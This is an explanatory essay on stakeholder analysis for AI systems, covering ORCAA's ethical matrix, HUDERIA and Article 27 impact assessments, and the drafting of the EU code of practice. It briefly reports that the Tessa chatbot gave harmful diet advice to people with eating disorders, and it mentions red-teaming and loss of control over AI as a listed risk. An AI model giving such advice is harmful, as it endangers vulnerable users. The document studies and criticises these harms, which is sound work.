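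ORCAA helped Colorado's insurance regulator apply a 2021 law against unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms. The law named the protected groups, which became the table's rows, and the regulator started with race and ethnicity in decisions about who gets life insurance and at what price. Its draft rules told insurers to compare approval rates across races, after allowing for factors such as age, tobacco use and the size of the policy. A statistically significant gap of more than five percentage points would require further investigation. This threshold is a much firmer test than a coloured cell, but taking the rows from a law leaves out any group the law doesn't name, such as people on low incomes.

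### A chatbot for people with eating disorders

MIT Sloan Management Review also describes a fuller matrix, for a chatbot called Tessa. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) took Tessa offline in May 2023 after it gave users harmful diet advice. NEDA had meant it to replace a telephone helpline. The matrix has five rows: everyone who chats with Tessa, visitors with eating disorders, NEDA, the developer X2AI, and psychologists and other practitioners. These are its cells, grouped by concern:

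| Concern | Grave (red) for | Moderate (yellow) for | Benefit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa gives toxic advice | Visitors with eating disorders, who could relapse | Other stakeholders | – |
| A public failure destroys trust in NEDA | NEDA, which would fail in its mission | Others, including practitioners (who lose a resource) and X2AI (which may lose a client) | – |
| Tessa gives helpful, evidence-based advice | – | – | Everyone |
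| Tessa costs less than the helpline | – | – | NEDA |

Each concern leads to a test. A red team could try to trick Tessa into giving toxic advice, and NEDA could regularly test it on questions with known correct answers. NEDA would set minimum results in advance and withdraw Tessa if it fell short.

One red cell stands for a person's relapse and the other for an organisation's reputation, and the colours don't indicate which NEDA should deal with first. The table also has no row for the five paid employees who lost their jobs when the helpline closed, or for those among its nearly 70,000 users in 2022 who needed to talk to a person. It therefore shows the saving as a benefit to NEDA but leaves out the harm to these two groups.

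ORCAA drew this matrix after Tessa failed, and imagined the stakeholders' concerns instead of interviewing anyone. It argues that an audit could have prevented the failure. That is plausible, but an example made with hindsight can't show that the method would have predicted the failure.

### What changed at HireVue

HireVue sells software that scores job candidates on their recorded interview answers and on games. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) examines its use for ranking early-career candidates. The top scorers went on to an interview, the lowest were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

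ORCAA interviewed teams inside HireVue, one of its clients, an AI fairness researcher, and organisations that represented neuro-atypical and minority candidates. It put their concerns in a matrix and discussed with HireVue which ones could be a "dealbreaker" for some stakeholder. The report doesn't include the finished matrix, but it lists four areas of concern and the status of each remedy. These are the main ones:

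| Concern | Began before the audit | Completed since | In progress or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score gaps between demographic groups | Tests for unequal pass rates; balanced training data | – | Study of accents |
| Assessments that don't work for everyone | Phasing out facial movement as a factor in scores | New treatment of very short answers; less sensitivity to choice of synonyms | Follow-up questions |
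| Candidates who opt out | – | – | Clearer advance notice; a survey of job-seekers |
| Candidates who don't know what the assessment looks for | Explanatory video; practice question | Clearer instructions; free practice for some students | More practice games |

Tests for unequal pass rates express a concern as a number. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.75 = 0.93. If the sample is large enough, HireVue treats a ratio above 0.8 as showing no practically significant disadvantage.

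The audit's clearest result concerns very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue's software sent about 5% of videos to a person to score because they contained too little material. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave more of these short answers. HireVue now lets the algorithm score them, which has closed the gap in how often candidates go to a human reviewer. This may not get more minority candidates interviews, since a person might have judged the same answers more generously than the software does. ORCAA gives no figures on that.

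The audit is easy to overrate. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) mentions it together with HireVue's decision to drop video-based features, but HireVue had started phasing those out earlier. HireVue (2021) called the audited case "representative" in a press release, but according to the audit report it may not be. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's word that it had carried out the remedies.

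### A power-interest grid with different questions

*Ethically Aligned Stakeholder Elicitation (EASE)*, by Kaila, Jääskeläinen and Holzapfel (2023), describes a 90-minute workshop for teams developing AI for the arts, which keeps the power-interest grid but uses it differently. A team first lists stakeholders using nine questions, such as who provides the data, who the data is about and who could be inadvertently harmed. It then places the stakeholders on the grid and discusses those with high interest.

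For powerful stakeholders, the team asks how to protect the project from harmful outside influence and whether it could put their power to good use. For those with little power, whom the *EASE Template* (2023) calls vulnerable, the team asks how they can complain or appeal, and how it could reduce harm to them and give them more influence. On the standard grid, these vulnerable stakeholders would only be "kept informed". The template also tells teams to turn the discussion into concrete action points.

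Seventeen people from six music-AI research teams tried the workshop in 2022. Each team named 16 stakeholders on average, or 13 without duplicates. One team hadn't thought of users as stakeholders until a question asked about them. That team and one other added artists whose styles are rare in the training data, and a third realised that it could give the musicians who supplied sounds more say over how those sounds were used. Several teams planned to involve users more, but Kaila and colleagues leave open whether they did.

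All the participants were volunteer researchers, so nobody from the vulnerable groups could correct them. Opinions tended to converge in small teams with a supervisor and a doctoral student. Many answers to the question about harm were about AI replacing people, which may have crowded out other harms. No question covered the power of funders.

Like the grid it builds on, EASE also overlooks people who don't know that a project affects them. A singer who is unaware that her recordings are in the training data scores low on both power and interest, and the workshop includes no questions about people in that corner of the grid.

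### Who chooses the columns and colours

O'Neil drew two matrices for COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that predicts whether US defendants will be rearrested within two years. DataIQ's *Assess biased algorithms with an ethical matrix* reports that the first followed an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. O'Neil coloured the cell for this finding red. The second used Northpointe's own definitions of fairness, including predictive parity, which means that a high-risk rating is equally likely to be right for each group.

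Both sides can be right about the same tool, as these invented figures show:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Later rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and rearrested | 40 | 16 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that were right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of people not rearrested who were rated high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

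The tool has predictive parity, but among people who won't be rearrested, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to be rated high-risk. A matrix with a column only for predictive parity would have no red cell. Adding a column for false positive rates exposes the conflict, though it doesn't settle which kind of fairness a court should want.

Whoever colours the cells has a similar influence. In the HireVue audit, organisations speaking for candidates supplied concerns, but ORCAA and HireVue discussed which to put first. O'Neil wants the matrix to serve people who "don't have a seat at the table". Letting those organisations see and dispute the coloured table would be an easy way to do that. European law obliges some organisations to list affected groups, but a matrix that includes every affected group can still have cells coloured wrongly.

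### Grave harms to a few and mild harms to many

Mepham and colleagues call adding up the cells "a serious misuse" of the matrix. The scores are imprecise, cells differ in weight, and a harm may count for more than a benefit of the same size. An invented matrix for software that screens benefit claims shows what can go wrong:

| | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Fairness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged claimants | –2 | –1 | –2 | –5 |
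| Other claimants | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Taxpayers | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Agency staff | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |

The sum is +1, so the software appears to do more good than harm. If the agency combines other claimants and taxpayers into one row, "the rest of the public", with the same scores, the sum falls to –1, even though nothing has changed for anyone. The sum also gives every row the same weight, whether it covers fifty people or five million, and doesn't show that one group bears all the harm.

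Weighting rows by their size would remove some of these faults but leave the hardest problem, which is that no cell records how bad a serious harm is relative to a small benefit. Suppose the software leaves 50 people unable to pay their rent and saves two million others ten minutes each. The time saved comes to about 333,000 hours, or roughly 6,700 hours for each person who can't pay. Someone who thinks missing the rent is as bad as losing 1,000 hours should favour the software, and someone who puts it at 10,000 hours should oppose it.

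Many people would reject this calculation. If all harms and benefits can be added, enough ten-minute savings can justify making any number of people homeless. But ignoring numbers altogether is no better, because a harm to one person would then matter as much as the same harm to a thousand. A reasonable middle position is to count people when the harms are of similar gravity, and not to let trivial benefits outweigh a grave harm. The drawback is that someone has to decide which benefits are trivial and which harms are grave. Adding up the cells in Mepham's matrix would assume the utilitarian view without argument, although he included autonomy and fairness to represent other views.

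ORCAA's red cells give small groups some protection, because a red cell stays red however many green cells surround it. But ORCAA's auditors also consider how many people a harm would affect, so they could mark a severe harm yellow if it affects very few people. They could avoid this by writing the likelihood, the number of people and the severity separately in each cell.

Sometimes both possible mistakes are grave, as with an algorithm in Pennsylvania that helps decide which reports of child abuse deserve a visit. Missing a real case leaves a child in an abusive home, while a false alarm could put a child in foster care needlessly. DataIQ quotes O'Neil as saying that she doesn't know the right balance between the two, but that anyone who uses such an algorithm has to choose a balance and should admit it.

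### The matrix as a guide to discussion

O'Neil accepts that judgements about cells are subjective and would differ between stakeholders. In her article for Dataiku, she replies that the matrix is there to make sure nobody overlooks an obvious problem and isn't "meant to be algorithmic itself". Schroeder and Palmer, who examine Mepham's version critically, likewise describe it as a set of moral premises meant to clarify and assist discussion.

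This is a good answer to the complaint that the matrix can't compute a verdict. But a company can still fill in the table, discuss its red cells and release the product unchanged. ORCAA leaves that decision to the organisation's leaders, and says that some systems may be too unpredictable to use at all. Leaders who go ahead could at least write next to each red cell why they accept the risk and who agreed to it.

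Discussion can also produce an option that wasn't in the table. The *Ethical Matrix Manual* points out that a technology may look better than the present situation and still be unacceptable compared with a third option. The benefits agency, for example, could keep the software but have an official check every flagged claim before any payment stops. Other claimants would still get their money sooner, and far fewer people would miss their rent.

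## Finding affected people in European impact assessments

An impact assessment is a structured study, usually done before deployment, of whom a system may harm and how. Organisations can choose to use an ethical matrix for this, and European officials have also written procedures for it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation whose 46 member states include every EU country, publishes a detailed, voluntary method called HUDERIA. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act sets out a much shorter procedure that many public bodies will have to follow from December 2027.

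Suppose a benefits agency receives 400,000 claims a year, one per person, and plans to sort them with AI. The agency will pay most claims at once and send the rest to a fraud officer, and those claimants will wait six weeks for their money. Before it starts using the software, the agency wants to know who could suffer.

### Where HUDERIA came from

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, drafted a method for an earlier Council of Europe committee. The draft, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, submitted in September 2021, already combined an analysis of the system's context with stakeholder engagement, impact assessment and mitigation. The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the final methodology in November 2024.

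The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adds questions and examples for the first stage. Countries that join the organisation's AI treaty have to manage AI risks but may use a different method. Those that choose HUDERIA may change the order of its four parts or leave some out.

### Context-based risk analysis

In the first part, a team gathers background on the system and lists the people who may affect it or be affected by it. The team can work from the project's business case and desk research. It then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. The 34 sets of questions about these factors cover the setting where an organisation will use the system, how developers built it, and how staff will run it.

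Several of the questions would help the benefits agency to find affected people:

- Will the system have an impact on children?
- Do the records behind it contain old patterns of discrimination?
- Could it harm the staff who operate it, for example through stress or excessive surveillance?
- Do its developers treat some kinds of error as more important than others, and who bears the errors they tolerate?

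The team also estimates how many people the system could affect. The Council of Europe's examples range from "small", a local charity's chatbot for survivors of domestic violence, to "very large", an identity platform for over 50 million people. The charity example mistakenly gives the number of employees, 60, instead of the number of survivors who would use the chatbot.

Next, the team maps possible harms onto 17 areas of concern, such as privacy, property and the rule of law. A lookup table suggests which areas matter in each sector. For family life and social care, which includes public benefits, it suggests seven:

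- physical and mental integrity
- privacy
- equality
- thought and religion
- property
- health and social security
- children

Justice is not among them, although a claimant whose payments stop needs a way to appeal, and HUDERIA's description of that area covers decisions by public administrators. The Council of Europe calls the table illustrative, but a hurried team could easily treat it as complete.

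In the last step, triage, the team can skip the rest of HUDERIA if it finds that harm is insignificant or unlikely. It also considers whether to use AI at all, or whether an existing process would solve the problem with less risk. The benefits agency might find, for instance, that a clearer claim form would prevent most of the mistakes that its fraud officers now investigate.

Triage spares people who run harmless systems unnecessary work, but it comes before anyone has to speak to an affected person. A team that overlooks a group during desk research will underestimate the risk, and may then skip the consultation that would have revealed the group. Because the order of steps is flexible, the agency could easily avoid this by telephoning two or three welfare-rights charities before triage.

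### Stakeholder engagement

The second part is optional. If an organisation runs it, the team analyses the stakeholders, considers its own blind spots, sets objectives, chooses a method of engagement and carries it out.

The team assesses each group's interests, rights, vulnerabilities and salience (how much priority it should get). The Council of Europe advises including the views of people who are disproportionately at risk, are particularly vulnerable to harm, or have little influence over the system's design or use. Little influence is therefore a reason to consult a group, although on a power-interest grid it would put the group in one of the boxes that get the least attention.

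The team then examines how its members' education, income and background limit what they notice. A benefits team whose members have never lived from one payment to the next may assume that a six-week delay is only an inconvenience. This reflection is useful only if the team acts on it, for example by inviting a debt adviser to join.

The method has to suit people who are isolated or lack internet access. An online survey would be a poor way to learn how claimants without a computer cope with a delay. As of April 2026, the Council of Europe had not yet written its detailed questions on salience or its examples of engagement methods, so the guidance was least detailed for the part of HUDERIA that depends most on contact with affected people. The Council planned to adopt both later that year.

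### Scale, scope, reversibility and probability

The third part revisits the harms from the first, adds any that stakeholders have raised, and assesses four variables. Severity consists of the first three:

- **Scale** is how serious the harm is for those who suffer it.
- **Scope** is how many people it affects and for how long.
- **Reversibility** is how far they can return to their earlier situation, or an equivalent one.
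- **Probability** is how likely the harm is to occur.

Under scope, the team also considers each group's exposure, meaning the share of its members whom the system harms. The Council of Europe gives the example of people on low incomes, who may be highly exposed to software that allocates benefits. In the invented agency, the software might treat irregular earnings as a sign of fraud:

| | Claimants with irregular earnings | Other claimants |
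|---|---|---|
| Claims a year | 40,000 | 360,000 |
| Genuine claims delayed | 7,200 | 10,800 |
| Exposure | 18% | 3% |

Most of the people wrongly delayed have regular earnings, so a simple count would put that group first. But someone with irregular earnings is six times as likely to be wrongly delayed. The agency needs the count to plan how many officers to hire, and each group's risk of wrongful delay to see that the software treats seasonal workers unfairly.

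The wording on probability can be read in two ways. The team could enter the probability that the software will delay some genuine claims, which is close to 100%, or the probability that it will delay a particular seasonal worker's claim, which is 18%. If the team enters 18% and also includes exposure under scope, it counts the same fact twice.

Vulnerable people may be more exposed to a harm (scope), suffer more from it (scale) and find recovery harder (reversibility). These effects can be separate. For example, a seasonal worker without savings may be more likely to face a delayed payment, may go hungry while waiting, and may still owe late fees after the money arrives. But a team that rates all three variables as worse simply because a group is "vulnerable" counts one impression three times.

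### What happened to the numerical index

The Turing Institute's proposal had a numerical risk index, but the adopted method sets no formula. The Council of Europe suggests that teams consider a way to combine the four variables, such as a calculation, a risk matrix or a set of rules. It leaves the choice to the teams or to the national authorities.

The choice can decide which harm comes first. Suppose the benefits team scores two harms from 1 to 4 on each variable, with 4 always the worst:

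| Harm | Scale | Scope | Irreversibility | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of claimants wait six weeks | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| A few dozen claimants lose their homes | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 11 |

The delay comes first whether the team adds the scores or multiplies them (64 against 32). Lost homes come first if the team has a rule that puts grave and irreversible harms above all others. The Council of Europe says that a method may consider both grave harms to a few people and mild harms to many, but does not say how to weigh one against the other.

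A compulsory index would have made assessments from different agencies easier to compare. But it would also have spread any fault in the formula to all of them, and the scores would still have depended on each team's judgement. Leaving the method open seems reasonable for guidance that has to suit both a hospital and a border agency. However, a team could score the harms first and then pick the method that gives the most convenient ranking, so it should write down its method before scoring.

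### The mitigation plan

In the last part, the team decides what to do about each harm and who will do it. The Council of Europe prefers avoiding a harm to reducing it, and either of these to putting it right afterwards. Compensation comes last. The benefits agency would have these options for delayed payments:

| Option | What the agency could do |
|---|---|
| Avoid | Pay every claimant while the fraud officer checks the claim |
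| Mitigate | Finish each check within a week |
| Restore | Pay the arrears, cover late fees and help the claimant to keep their home |
| Compensate | Pay damages for losses that nobody can undo |

The agency uses severity and probability to help decide which harms to tackle first. The plan may also prioritise harms that become harder to reverse with time, for example by helping a claimant facing eviction this week before one whose rent is due next month. The team can also reconsider whether to use AI at all.

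The plan should, where appropriate, explain to affected people how to seek a remedy. A claimant who doesn't know that software delayed her payment can't challenge the delay. The agency also sets dates for reviewing the assessment, because the software, the benefit rules and the claimants will change.

### What Article 27 requires

*Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as amended in 2026, which legally requires some deployers to carry out these assessments. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do so when they deploy AI for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Other deployers, such as banks and insurers, must do so when they use AI to judge people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt.

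The benefits agency would be covered, because Annex III includes software that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. Listed systems that pose no significant risk can be exempt if the provider (the company that supplies the system) documents its reasons. Software that only sorts letters by subject might qualify for this exemption, but software that flags suspicious claimants shouldn't.

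The assessment has six parts:

- how the organisation will use the system
- for how long and how often it will use it
- which categories of people and groups its use is likely to affect "in the specific context"
- which specific harms those people could suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The third item is the stakeholder map, and the Act doesn't specify how detailed it must be. An agency might list only "claimants and their households". Listing seasonal workers, disabled claimants and claimants with poor literacy separately would be far more useful, because each group could suffer a different harm. The phrase "specific context" supports the longer list, but the article has no equivalent of HUDERIA's questions to help an agency write one.

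To identify the harms, the agency has to take account of information from the provider, which should know where its software makes mistakes. But if the provider tested the software only on people with steady jobs, the agency won't learn about seasonal workers from the test results.

Article 27 doesn't require an agency to consult affected people or their representatives, rank harms by severity or probability, or publish the assessment. The agency has to send its results to the national authority that supervises AI products, and update the assessment if it thinks something has changed. An agency that never hears from people whose claims are delayed may therefore see no reason to update it.

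### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act. It was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including those in Article 27, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

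Some software may go unassessed even after the deadline. Article 27 applies to the first use of a system, and the Omnibus confirms a grace period for any type of system already on the market before the deadline, for as long as its design doesn't change significantly. An agency that begins sorting claims with software in 2027 may therefore not have to assess it when the deadline arrives, although its claimants will face the same delays.

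The Omnibus also changed how the assessment relates to the one that data protection law already requires for risky uses of personal data. In the earlier wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces, the new assessment had to "complement" the data protection assessment. An agency may now refer to relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in. This saves work, but a data protection assessment is mainly about the people whose data an organisation processes, so an agency that copies the list of people from it could leave out a claimant's sister who lends her the rent.

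Another amendment could help agencies find unequal treatment. To check whether the software delays disabled claimants more often, an agency needs to know who is disabled, but the law restricts the use of health data. The European Union now lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and no other data would be enough. Nobody has to run the check, but deployers that use the data must protect it and delete it afterwards.

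The EU's AI Office has to produce a questionnaire for Article 27, which may include an automated tool. The office was still developing it after the Omnibus was adopted, according to the *AI Impact Assessment Template* from Aona AI, a software company. Agencies that want to start earlier can use academic work such as *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), which covers the key elements of a model template. The design of the official questionnaire will matter a lot, because a blank box labelled "affected groups" is likely to get a short answer, while a question about who would struggle most with a six-week delay makes an agency think about particular people.

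### Whom the benefits agency would find

The two procedures would probably bring out these groups:

| Group | HUDERIA | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants with wrongly delayed payments | Yes, benefits software is a recurring example | Yes |
| Seasonal workers, disabled people and others whom the software delays more often | Yes, through questions on exposure and vulnerability | Only if the agency divides claimants finely enough |
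| People wrongly told to repay benefits | Yes, the section on social security mentions repayment | Only if the agency includes this use |
| Children of claimants | Yes, they have their own question and area of concern | Only if the agency looks beyond the claimant |
| Staff who operate the software | Yes, through a question about operators' rights | Perhaps only as human overseers |
| Former claimants whose records trained the software | Probably, through questions about personal data | Probably not, because training comes before "use" |
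| Relatives, landlords and food banks who help during a delay | Possibly, through questions about indirect effects | Only if the agency counts indirect effects |
| People who decide not to claim | Easily missed | Easily missed |

HUDERIA does better mainly because it gives the team specific questions. Article 27 is broad enough to cover most of these groups, but an agency has to think of them on its own.

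People who decide not to claim are hard to find by either route. Someone whose neighbour waited six weeks for money may take out a loan instead of applying. The agency then has no record of a claim, delay or complaint from this person, and its figures may even improve as applications fall. A welfare-rights adviser might well know of such cases, but the agency can complete an Article 27 assessment, or stop a HUDERIA assessment at triage, without speaking to an adviser.

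The Council of Europe designed HUDERIA to be compatible with the EU's assessment, so the agency could use HUDERIA's questions to identify the categories of people and the harms that Article 27 requires it to list. Article 27 would give the agency a legal reason to do the work, and HUDERIA's questions would make it more likely to notice the less obvious groups.

### The burden on small bodies

A thorough assessment requires many judgements. HUDERIA advises assessors to consider all four variables for each area of concern and each affected group. With the seven suggested areas and the eight groups in the table, one piece of software would require 224 judgements (7 × 8 × 4). Many would be quick, since the software is unlikely to affect, for example, a landlord's religious freedom.

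Speakers at a 2025 session of EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance, discussed what this would mean for small companies, municipalities and public institutions. Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* reports proposals for training, visual guides and shared libraries of material. *The Council of Europe Expert Group*, an account of an expert meeting in Strasbourg by the consultancy RegHorizon, also calls for simpler tools that work in practice.

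Triage is HUDERIA's main answer to this objection, and it should work for harmless systems. It does little for a small town that sorts benefit claims, because the possible harm to each claimant is as serious as in a large city. Article 27 does not exempt small public bodies either.

Sharing assessments would help more. Under Article 27, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, or on one by the provider. If twenty towns buy the same software, one could assess it thoroughly and the others could reuse most of the work, though each would still need to check its own population. An assessment from a university town might not mention seasonal workers, who could be a large share of claimants in a fishing port.

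### Box-ticking and the evidence so far

Critics also worry that organisations will fill in the forms and change nothing. *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments*, a news post by the AI auditing company BABL AI, describes a method meant to go beyond checklists. The method's open questions are harder to answer with a bare "yes" or "no", but a team can still copy a paragraph from its last assessment. Simplifying the forms to reduce the work for small bodies could make this easier.

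Outside scrutiny is a stronger safeguard. An agency must send its Article 27 results to the supervising authority. The Omnibus clarifies that public bodies responsible for protecting fundamental rights can request documents through that authority, which should respond without undue delay. An equality body could then find out why an assessment never mentions disabled claimants. But it would have to suspect a problem first, and Article 27 doesn't require an agency to get approval before using the software.

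Very little evidence shows how either procedure works in practice. BABL AI reported that pilots of HUDERIA would inform an updated version due in early 2026. The Council of Europe approved new material in February 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published results from the pilots. It had launched a HUDERIA Academy and Platform in June 2025 to put the method into use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment* (2025).

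Practitioners discussed implementation at a two-day meeting in Strasbourg in February 2026. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) notes that they met under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what. The rule may have helped officials speak frankly about failures, but it makes it hard for outsiders to learn which agencies had them.

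No agency has yet had to complete an Article 27 assessment, so nobody can know whether the duty will protect people. A better test than counting completed forms would be to publish what each agency changed because of its assessment, as ORCAA did for HireVue, and to check a year later whether the people who complained belonged to groups on the agency's list.

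## The EU code of practice: which risks were chosen and who was heard

Article 27 leaves each organisation to work out whom its system may harm. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU has named some of the harms that companies should examine. Its AI Act requires the makers of these models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models, but gives only examples. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies a list. The European Commission, the EU's executive, released the code's final text on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

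Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, companies that sign will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. Campaigners argue that the drafters' choice of whom to listen to distorted their choice of which risks to list.

### Nine months of drafting

The Commission's AI Office invited applications in July 2024 and held the first plenary on 30 September, with nearly 1,000 participants. They included model companies, firms that build on their models, civil society groups, authors' organisations and academics, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* web page (March 2025). Four groups divided the work, with one covering transparency and copyright and the others covering risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance.

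Thirteen outside experts led the groups and wrote the text (Euronews, 2025). The AI Office chose these chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests in the matter, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The chairs had only three weeks to consider 354 submissions on the first draft, about 27 per chair, and rewrite the text. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) set a deadline of 28 November 2024 for comments, and the second draft came out on 19 December. Participants then had four weeks over Christmas to comment on the second draft. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, records 336 submissions from that round.

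### Separate meetings for model companies

The Commission also invited model companies to separate workshops with the chairs. The first took place in October 2024, before there was a draft, and the fourth round was due in late March 2025.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, appeared at the end of April 2025 and draws on interviews with insiders and an analysis of lobbying papers. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the workshops, which implies a list of just over 30 organisations. About 350 others had no access. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft, and a participant said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

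Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Organisations of other kinds did outnumber developers by more than ten to one, but one of the 350 could do much less at a working-group meeting than Google could at a workshop. Participants submitted questions beforehand, others voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. The campaigners reported that nobody could speak or type a comment during the meeting. According to the Commission's web page, however, participants could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks.

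Voting on questions sets priorities, and it favours concerns that many participants share. A question that is vital to five authors' associations will lose to one that mildly interests fifty software firms. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council complains of flawed procedures that favoured the AI industry. The associations could have looked for allies, but the Council's secretary general had asked for a full list of participants and not received one, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards.

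The Commission had not replied to the campaigners' questions when they published. It had already said on its web page that model companies were the code's "main addressees" and that the AI Office was ensuring transparency about the workshops. The campaigners' sources said that participants never received the promised minutes. In a closing statement, which appears with the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the safety working groups wrote that they had used feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts. They did not mention the dispute over access.

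The Commission's explanation is only partly convincing. Companies that have to carry out a test know best what it would cost and whether it would work, so it makes sense to consult them in detail about testing. That is a much weaker reason to hear them separately on which risks should count, because every risk left off the list saves them work. The Commission could have limited the workshops to testing methods and discussed the list of risks with everyone. Still, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society.

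Complaints continued after the third draft. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

That month the two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The complaint concerned consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting, according to Kroet (2025) in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported the campaigners' claim that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns.

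Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written submissions. There were hundreds of submissions and three weeks to read them, so a summary could easily determine what a chair noticed. But the campaigners' report gives no example of a slanted summary, and a professor of public management consulted by the campaigners said that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest.

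### From six systemic risks to four

In the first draft, signatories had to treat six risks as systemic. Four of them are still compulsory in the final code:

| Risk in the first draft | Status in the final code |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Every signatory must assess it |
| Cyberattacks | Every signatory must assess it |
| Loss of control over AI models | Every signatory must assess it |
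| Large-scale persuasion and manipulation | Every signatory must assess it, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Automated AI research | A possible source of risk |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Conditional |

The chairs explained in the second draft that a capability is not a risk in itself, which is why the treatment of automated AI research changed. A model that can improve other models causes harm only if one of those models does something harmful. The final code still lists this ability as a possible cause of loss of control.

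The entry on manipulation became narrower. The first draft included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. The final version covers the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, so a model that misleads millions by mistake would not obviously qualify. False content is instead one of the examples companies must consider. The Delphi panel later put false information among its five most severe risks.

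The second draft kept discrimination on the compulsory list and introduced a weaker category of additional risks, though companies could already add risks of their own choosing under the first draft. The third draft moved discrimination into the weaker category, which it labelled "other types of risk for potential consideration".

### When a company has to assess discrimination

The final code is somewhat firmer than the third draft. A company must draw up a list of risks that could be systemic, using examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentration of power. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. Three characteristics are essential:

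- The risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread at scale through the companies that use the model.

Suppose 10,000 employers use software built on one advanced model to sort job applications, and the model marks down applicants with foreign names. The effect on the market is probably significant, and it spreads through all 10,000 employers. But if an older model has the same bias, the company can argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and assess it no further, even though just as many applicants miss out on jobs.

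The argument for this condition is that the code is meant to cover only what is new about the most advanced models. The chairs assumed that the duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and other parts of the AI Act cover hiring software. But those parts won't apply until December 2027. The condition also gives too little weight to a model's reach. An applicant rejected by one biased employer can apply elsewhere, unless the other employers rely on the same model. The code lists growth with a model's reach as a "contributing" characteristic of a risk, not an essential one.

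Even if a company identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it has more freedom than with the four compulsory risks, for which it must define measurable levels of danger based on what the model can do. It may use different criteria for any other risk if such levels aren't suitable.

The code doesn't rank the four risks. A company has to estimate the probability and severity of each, and may use a score, a probability distribution or a risk matrix. One of the code's examples is a matrix entry that combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Two companies could therefore judge the same risk in formats that can't be compared, and one company's matrix could put its risks in the wrong order.

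### Objections from rights groups

In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) argues on legal grounds against the demotion of discrimination as a risk. It points out that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights, and that Recital 110 (part of the Act's explanatory preamble) mentions harmful bias, discrimination and privacy. Another participant, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), warned that the third draft had moved further from protecting fundamental rights.

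The third draft required companies to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 objected that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. About eight current and former members of the European Parliament also expressed "great concern" to the Commission.

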